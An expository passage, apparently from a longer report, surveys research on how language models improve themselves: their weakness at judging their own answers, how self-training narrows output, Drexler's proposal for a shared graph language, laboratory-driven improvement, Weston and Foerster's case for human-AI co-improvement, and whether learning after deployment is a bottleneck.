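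Models are often worst at judging answers to the problems they most need help with. In one experiment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model compared pairs of answers from a smaller one, where user feedback had guided one answer in each pair. The large model preferred the guided answer 87.7% of the time when it could correct the answer without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when it needed the feedback itself. Random choice would give 50%, so its judgments were still useful in the second case.

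*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, questions the common assumption that checking an answer is always easier than producing one. It describes models that correct a mistake in a user's text but miss the same mistake in their own, and other models that favour their own answers.

Larger models seem better at improving themselves, but the size needed depends on the task. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a model with about a billion weights often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when it revised them. A model with 4 billion weights improved at logic puzzles about two or three people who each either always lie or always tell the truth, but it could not judge its own answers well enough to progress to puzzles with six to eight people. Models with 12 billion weights or more came closer to the results of training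 with correct answers. Other studies have reported self-improvement in models with as few as 1.5 billion weights.

Even successful self-training can narrow what a model produces. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) measured how often at least one of K attempts solved a problem. Self-training raised this rate when K was small but slightly lowered it when K was large.

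Self-training can raise a model's average success rate while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. With 100 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first and has an 87% chance of solving the second. If self-training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average success rate of a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%. But the model can no longer solve the second problem, so it can't produce a correct solution to learn from in the next round.

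*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to solve problems did not improve its ability to check its solutions, but training it to check them also made it better at solving problems. This could allow a model's improvements to build on each other, provided there is a reliable way to tell during training which checks were right.

### What outside text adds

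Zweiger and colleagues argue that self-judging methods are limited by the model's ability to evaluate, and that learning from outside data is more powerful and scalable. Outside text supplies information that self-criticism cannot, such as the fact that Okoye replaced Reiss. It can also expose mistakes, for example when a published solution contradicts the model's.

But the system still has to judge what it reads. If it cannot tell a sound proof from a flawed one, reading more proofs will not reliably help. NELL's errors grew even though it was constantly reading new pages. Tests that don't depend on the model's own judgment are stronger, such as running a program, checking a formal proof or repeating an experiment. These exist for much of mathematics and programming, but not for most claims about who runs a firm.

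Drexler (2021) argues in *Language for Intelligent Machines* that AI systems need to write as well as read. People built up knowledge over centuries by reading, assessing what they had read and writing down what was worth keeping. Drexler argues that machines need to do the same for a shared body of knowledge, so that one system's useful discovery could help every other system without each having to repeat the work.

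Drexler proposes that machines write in a language of their own, made of graphs instead of sentences. A graph is a network of linked points, and each point would hold an embedding. An embedding can stand for any word, an image, or a shade of meaning that no word captures. A graph can represent the grammar of any sentence and more complicated relationships too. Drexler concludes that such a language could express everything ordinary language can and more. Panini's network of questions and answers is a modest step in this direction, though it still uses ordinary words.

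Machines could translate existing human text into this form and then compare, combine and correct it. The amount of text should not be an obstacle. Drexler notes that Google's translation service already processed more than 30 trillion words a year, about a hundred times as many as GPT-3 had trained on.

A shared store of this kind would support the first premise, because machines could add knowledge to the supply of text as well as use it up. It would not solve the problem of judgement, because a richer language can express a false claim as precisely as a true one, and a mistake in the store could reach every system that reads it. The store's value would depend on how well its contributors checked one another's work.

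### How the leading models improve

As of late 2026, the leading laboratories improve their models mainly through new training runs, and AI does a growing share of the research behind those runs. An AI agent might read papers and records of earlier experiments, suggest a change to the training method and write the code to test it. If the change works, the laboratory can use it to train the next model, which then helps with further research. This is a form of self-improvement by the whole laboratory, and it involves experiments, large amounts of computation and human decisions as well as reading.

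In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) classify self-improvement by what a system can change. Ordinary training changes only the weights. A model that writes its own study material also changes the training data. Other systems can change their training objective, their architecture or their code. In the most ambitious form, recursive self-improvement, a system changes all of these to design a series of better successors. In December 2025, Weston and Foerster called this "currently theoretical".

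One proposal is that laboratories should build AI that does research with people instead of trying to replace them. Its proponents expected this to be faster because humans and AI are good at different things, and safer because people could correct the direction at each step. They also expected AI to outpace people in more and more areas, which would weaken the argument about speed. The safety argument requires only that people can notice and stop a harmful change, even if AI is better at research.

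#### Whether learning after deployment is a bottleneck

Researchers disagree about whether fixed weights are holding AI back. Fan and colleagues believe they are, and consider self-rewriting a necessary step towards recursive self-improvement. They compare a frozen model unfavourably with a person, whose brain changes while it works. At Brellin, for example, a new engineer gradually learns which faults matter and whom to ask about them. An assistant with fixed weights starts each conversation with only its original training and whatever notes the software supplies, and notes are a poor substitute for skills that nobody can describe well.

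Zweiger and colleagues also argue that if developers run out of human text, further progress will depend on models producing their own useful training material. They imagine a model that reads new academic papers and learns from the explanations and implications it writes. This argument supports improving self-generated data more than it supports learning after deployment, since a developer could use the same material to train the next release.

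Learning after deployment may not be a bottleneck for self-improvement, since models have already improved greatly without changing their weights after release. Weston and Foerster attribute past advances to combinations of new data and new methods, such as large image collections and better neural networks, web text and larger language models, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. None of these required a deployed model to keep learning. Developers can also test lessons from use and put them into the next release, and retrieval and notes can cover much of what changes in between.

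The record favours this second view for general ability, because new training runs have clearly been enough to produce large gains. The first view is stronger for long-term work in one place, where the assistant needs skills specific to Brellin that will never matter enough for the developer to include them in a general release. Even there, a model that learned continuously would have to do better than the same model with good notes, and models updated repeatedly with today's methods still forget too much of what they learn.
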